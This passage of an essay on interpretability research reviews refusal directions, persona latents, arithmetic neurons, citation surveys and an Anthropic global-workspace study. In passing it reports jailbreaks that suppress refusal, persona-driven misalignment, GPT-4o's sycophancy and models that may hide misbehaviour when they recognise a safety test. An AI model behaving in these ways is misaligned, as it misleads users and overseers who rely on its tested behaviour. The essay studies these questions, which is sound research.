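A finding can show these signs and still be wrong. In 2021, Geva and colleagues proposed that an MLP works like a memory in which patterns in the text act as keys to stored information. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) credits this idea with motivating methods for editing individual facts in a model's weights. These methods work, but they can also work in layers where the fact is supposedly absent, so their success doesn't confirm that facts are stored the way the idea describes. Agreement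 between two results is also weak evidence if the same people or methods produced both.

### Refusal and personas

Research on refusal shows all three signs. Ifebi and colleagues measured activations along the English refusal direction to explain why models comply with harmful requests in some languages, and their explanation fails if that direction does not control refusal. Other researchers corrected the claim that there is a single direction when they found several and separated harmfulness from refusal, but the interventions in the paper that made the claim still count as evidence. Some of the reuse was only technical. Wollschläger and colleagues used the original direction to generate replies for their search, so it had to produce suitable examples but did not have to be the model's own mechanism.

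The convergence comes from work on monitoring that Nanda described in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. His team wanted to detect harmful requests using little compute, so they trained probes to do this and tested them on jailbreaks that the probes had not seen. The models often answered these prompts, but the probes could still tell from the models' activations that the prompts were harmful. Nanda concludes that the models still recognised the harm and that the jailbreaks only stopped them from refusing because of it.

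Zhao and colleagues had found the same separation, but the two results do not fully agree. The interviewer mentioned a detection rate of 99.9%, which Nanda called technically true but less impressive than people would assume. Zhao and colleagues' detector missed many of the harmful requests that Llama 3 and Qwen 2 answered by mistake. Jailbreaks may disrupt a different step from the one that fails when a model answers a harmful request by mistake. Nanda also co-wrote the original refusal paper, so his team already had experience with the subject.

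Later studies are starting to build on the persona findings too. Vetter and colleagues' search for the web pages behind persona latents depends on the finding that such latents can cause misalignment, which they first checked in their own models. Marks and colleagues rely on several persona studies for their general account of the Assistant. Two studies with different starting points also reached partly similar conclusions. OpenAI, investigating a training fault, linked the malicious behaviour to characters from pre-training. Lu and colleagues began with an open question and found that the default Assistant also draws on such characters.

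It is less clear whether later work is refining the persona explanation or replacing it. Li and colleagues found that bad behaviour fades with distance from the training data. This may only narrow the explanation, but if distance alone predicts behaviour as well as personas do, the personas may add nothing. Researchers are therefore building on a premise that could still change a good deal.

### Arithmetic

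In arithmetic, later research has built on the studies that began with a general question, but not on the well-known diagnosis that neurons for Bible verses make Llama say 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Naganna and colleagues tested whether the same heuristic neurons work in symbols, words and code. Their test assumes that these neurons exist, as Nikankin and colleagues had found. The helix finding refines the same account by describing the number representation that the neurons seem to use as input. The closest follow-up to the Bible-verse diagnosis attributed the error to attention heads instead, and its figures contradict one another.

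This difference is understandable, because anyone who studies arithmetic can use a claim about how models represent numbers, whereas a list of neurons behind one mistake is useful mainly to people interested in that mistake. The diagnosis suggests a broader idea, that irrelevant meanings of an ambiguous string interfere with simple tasks, and it would have been easier to build on if someone had tested that idea on many other strings.

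### What citations and surveys show

Tracing lines of work by hand can overstate how much later research builds on earlier findings, because it favours studies that had successors. The most systematic evidence comes from natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) built a network of 185,384 papers, starting from those published between 2018 and 2023 at two leading conferences, ACL and EMNLP. They also surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability.

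A randomly chosen interpretability paper from the 2023 conferences had more citations than a randomly chosen machine-translation paper 57.1% of the time. Most citations of the interpretability papers came from papers on other subjects. But you can't tell from a count why a paper was cited. Other papers cited influential interpretability work mostly as background, less often for its methods, and least often to compare results.

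The team also read the titles and abstracts of 456 papers outside interpretability that the most-cited interpretability papers had strongly influenced. Over a third proposed new methods, which counts against the complaint that interpretability research never changes how anyone builds models. However, 28 of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability showed no strong influence from any interpretability work.

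The survey answers also suggest that later research builds on interpretability findings. Of the respondents who worked on other subjects, 60% said interpretability gave them research ideas and 65% said it changed how they thought about models' abilities and limits. Most respondents agreed that the field would have progressed more slowly without interpretability findings, but most did not agree that progress would have been impossible. People who worked on interpretability, or read a lot of it, rated its effect on progress lower than others did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that this group may know the average paper better, while outsiders mostly see the famous ones.

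When asked what was missing, a quarter of those who answered mentioned the lack of a big picture or a unified understanding. One wanted the field to work towards a higher-level understanding "instead of focusing on interesting individual behaviors". The team's first recommendation is to look for general truths about architectures and behaviours, and to try to combine existing results, rather than add more findings about single models.

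These figures are now mostly of historical interest because the survey closed in June 2024, before nearly all the work on refusal directions and personas. The team also counted any paper that aimed at a deeper understanding of language systems, including many that did not study a model's internals. They left out the machine-learning conferences and blog posts where much of the research on internals appears.

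Orgad and colleagues, who include two members of the earlier team, take the same data to mean that the influence has been mostly conceptual, because in most citations researchers do not credit interpretability with changing training, architecture or evaluation. They add that 21.8% of submissions to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough. They want researchers to judge interpretability by the decisions it makes possible, but accept that exploratory work is also needed.

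A finding can add to fundamental understanding even if it has only influenced how researchers think. A true discovery about how models represent behaviour would probably change what researchers believe before it changed how they build anything. But a false finding could also change their beliefs, so citations don't show whether a finding is true.

Growth in the number of papers is even weaker evidence that later research builds on earlier findings, because the papers could be unconnected case studies. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability at three venues in 2025, after 3.7-fold growth, and suggests there could be 300 to 500 a year by 2027.

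### Whether the results are solid enough to build on

Researchers can only build on results that others can reproduce. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, had AI agents check 30 pieces of interpretability research by running the code as well as reading the report. Over 90% failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one check of coherence, such as whether the evidence supported the conclusions. One report described a circuit's quality score as measured on a set of examples, but only some of them had been used. The score was 0.66 in the report and 0.72 in the replication.

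The published literature is probably in better shape than this suggests. AI agents had written 20 of the 30 pieces, and only ten came from human researchers. The scoring was also strict, because a single failed check counted against the whole project. If a project has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent checks, its chance of failing at least one is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Even so, some of the human researchers' code had the same kinds of faults, and human reviewers had missed 51 of the problems the agents reported.

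Bai and colleagues also include a check in which an agent reads the original research and tests whether its findings hold for a new model, new data or a related task. If the agent cannot use the findings to predict anything new, the original study may have described only its own setting. Running this check on the main refusal and persona papers would be more informative than counting their citations.

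### Practical gains

Defenders of interpretability often answer sceptics by pointing to improvements it has made possible. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, says the list could be very long. His examples include a technique for visualising image models, which helped its inventors design a record-breaking classifier in 2013, and causal abstraction, a framework for testing explanations, which improved steering. These are mainly successes for methods, and a visualisation technique can help someone design a better model without establishing anything about models in general.

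Induction heads are a better example of a finding. These attention heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, so a model that has read "Mrs Dalloway" once can complete the name when "Mrs" appears again. Potts credits their discovery with improving the design of state space models, which process text differently from the transformers where researchers found the heads.

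Potts defines interpretability broadly enough to include any careful study of how networks learn, even informal analysis guided by intuition. By that definition, almost every major advance would owe something to interpretability. He acknowledges that he has no success story from AI safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or a direction to find the cause. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, published after his essay, is a stronger candidate for a success story, but it mostly gave Anthropic a better test rather than an explanation.

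The survey by Barez and colleagues gives a rough idea of which general claims the field treats as central. Its chapter on core hypotheses covers linear representation, superposition, privileged access and the universality of representations across models. The survey also uses induction heads as a case study in three chapters. Refusal and personas are not among the core hypotheses. Applied studies rely on linear representation whenever they compute a direction, so they have so far used the field's general ideas more than they have added to them.

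### Methods, mechanisms and future models

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind thinks interpretability has contributed mostly methods to safety. Today's models are very different from the future systems the team worries about, so most insights into today's models are not directly useful, but evidence about which techniques work carries over. The team counts a project as a contribution to understanding only if what it explains matters for safety in its own right.

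This judgement is about how useful the insights are, and it leaves open whether they are true or general. The finding that a model can recognise harm without refusing is a claim about models, whether or not it is useful for safety. The team also thinks the field has succeeded by describing the legible structure in networks and has made little progress on the messy rules. If that is right, researchers could accumulate findings about refusal and personas for years without explaining the whole computation.

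Gao draws the opposite lesson from the difference between present and future systems. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he argues that researchers need to know why things work, and he expects this knowledge to compound. Researchers would learn a lot about making GPT-2 interpretable from a fully interpretable GPT-1, the small first model in OpenAI's series. They might also notice motifs that recur across models and use them to make their methods more efficient.

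Induction heads partly support this argument, since knowledge of a mechanism proved useful for a different architecture. But they are only one example, and Gao's own circuits come from models that his team trained to be easy to understand. He thinks it should be possible to extend the technique to existing models, which would be a much better test of whether the knowledge carries over.

The commenter who doubted that anyone could hold a whole model in mind also doubts that people could understand it perfectly one question at a time, because being certain why a model refused a request would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the network invalidates the answer. The commenter still likes most ambitious projects and thinks many are more likely to apply to very different future systems, so the disagreement is more about the goal than about what to fund. Nanda similarly told 80,000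 Hours that he used to see a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal, and now sees a high chance that it will be a medium one.

In another comment on Gao's post, a mathematician asked whether researchers could have a valid explanation of a model for each small region of its inputs and still have no global explanation. Applied findings would then be true but would not combine into a general understanding, which would be a problem for both camps. Some of the refusal results fit this pattern, because different kinds of refusal partly depend on different directions, and the structure varies between models. The evidence for a shared late decision suggests otherwise, since it connects several of the local explanations.

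### Planning and curiosity

People also disagree about whether researchers who plan for practical results are less likely to discover anything fundamental. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post, whom others in the thread call Richard, argued that reasoning about impact, comparative advantage and ten-year outcomes steers people away from important science. He said Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out the theories. He thinks one sign of scientific research is that it could teach us something fundamental about intelligence.

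Several people disagreed with him. One replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, which can substantially reduce the risks from AI without a theory of intelligence. Another objected that curiosity about intelligence helped create those risks. Google DeepMind's team concedes that undirected exploration might produce the most important insights, and says its members disagree about how much of it to do. The team wants some of the field to work that way, but expects researchers to explore too much because they enjoy it.

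The studies above support a mixture of open-ended exploration and research on specific faults. The assistant axis and the latents for familiar names came from exploration, while the toxic persona latent came from studying a specific fault. In all three cases, researchers then had to intervene on the model before they could use the pattern to make a claim about its behaviour.

Performance targets could also gradually push out research aimed at understanding. Studying a model's internals takes more effort than rewriting a prompt or fine-tuning. If a team keeps only the projects that beat these simpler methods on some measure, it will drop work that explains a lot but fixes few problems, even though nobody decided that explanation was unimportant. The risk is realistic, since Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often outperformed interpretability methods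 at steering language models.

The risk that researchers will abandon explanations depends on what they measure. Google DeepMind accepts a correct prediction as a practical test. Orgad and colleagues argue that applying a finding can show that it reflects the model rather than an artefact of the analysis. A team has little reason to abandon explanations if it rewards correct predictions, but it does have a reason if it rewards only the largest improvement.

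### A global workspace

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) reached a general finding from a different starting point, a theory from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and a piece of information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that the other processes can read. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, asked whether language models contain something with the same functions. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

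They started with representations that a model is ready to put into words. To find these, they built a tool called the Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change to an activation in one layer affects the activations in the last layer:

J = average of ∂h(last layer, token t′) / ∂h(this layer, token t)

The symbol ∂ stands for a small change. The average covers a thousand prompts and every token t′ from t onwards, so J captures what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later, rather than its effect in one conversation. Multiplying an activation by J converts it into the form the last layer uses, and the model's output table then turns the result into a score for each word.

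Suppose a middle-layer activation is (3, 0), and the output table gives the word "fraud" a score equal to the second number in the last layer. The logit lens, an older tool, treats the middle layer as though it were the last one, so it gives "fraud" a score of 0. If a change to the first number in the middle layer usually produces an equal change in the second number in the last layer, J turns (3, 0) into (0, 3), and the score is 3. The new lens can therefore be used on earlier layers where the logit lens produces nonsense.

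Only a few words score highly at any moment. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the set of activations made up of a few such word directions, and they tested whether it does more than prepare the model to speak. In one experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish while the researchers replaced "Spanish" in the J-space with "French". When asked, Claude named the language as French and gave the franc as the country's old currency, but it kept writing in Spanish. When the researchers suppressed the J-space more broadly, Claude remained fluent and struggled mainly with complex reasoning.

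The account also led to the surprising prediction that training a model to say something when interrupted should affect how it behaves when uninterrupted, since on this account the model reasons with representations of things it might say. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved in uninterrupted conversations, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Removing the new representations from the J-space largely reversed the improvement. This reversal is good evidence for the account only if the same removal does less harm to a model without the extra training, since deleting concepts such as "honest" might make any model behave worse.

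Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the study. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory welcome the parallels but list differences, including that the brain sustains its workspace with feedback loops that the model largely lacks. They also note that the J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in any layer. Nanda independently replicated some of the findings in an open-weight model, which is encouraging for such a recent result.

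The workspace study draws less on applied research than its subject might suggest. Its main hypothesis comes from neuroscience, and its lens is developed from an existing tool. The introduction mentions representations of desperation and of being in an evaluation, but only as examples of what models are known to represent, so the argument for a workspace would still hold if those findings were wrong.

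The applied findings matter more because later results agree with them than because later work builds on them. Removing J-space representations such as "fake" and "fictional" during safety tests could bring out hidden misbehaviour, much as subtracting evaluation-awareness vectors had in the earlier audit. Chat training also gave the J-space the Assistant's point of view, so concern for the user could appear there while the model was still reading the message. This fits the account in which training develops a particular character from what the base model already has.

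The audit and the workspace study did not converge independently. Both were done at Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Lindsey worked on both. Other members of the workspace team had worked on persona vectors, emergent misalignment and the number helix. Experience from applied projects may have influenced the workspace study in ways its citations don't show.

Other researchers have already adopted the lens as a tool, and Barez and colleagues devote a section to it. It is too early to know whether others will rely on the claim about a workspace, but discussion of that claim has already drawn on an older finding. Anthropic's earlier research showed that when Claude adds two numbers, its explanation of how it did so has little to do with the pathways it used. Dehaene and Naccache cite this as a sign that a model, like a person, may have only limited access to its own automatic processing. Their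 conclusion about introspection would be weaker if the arithmetic result were wrong.
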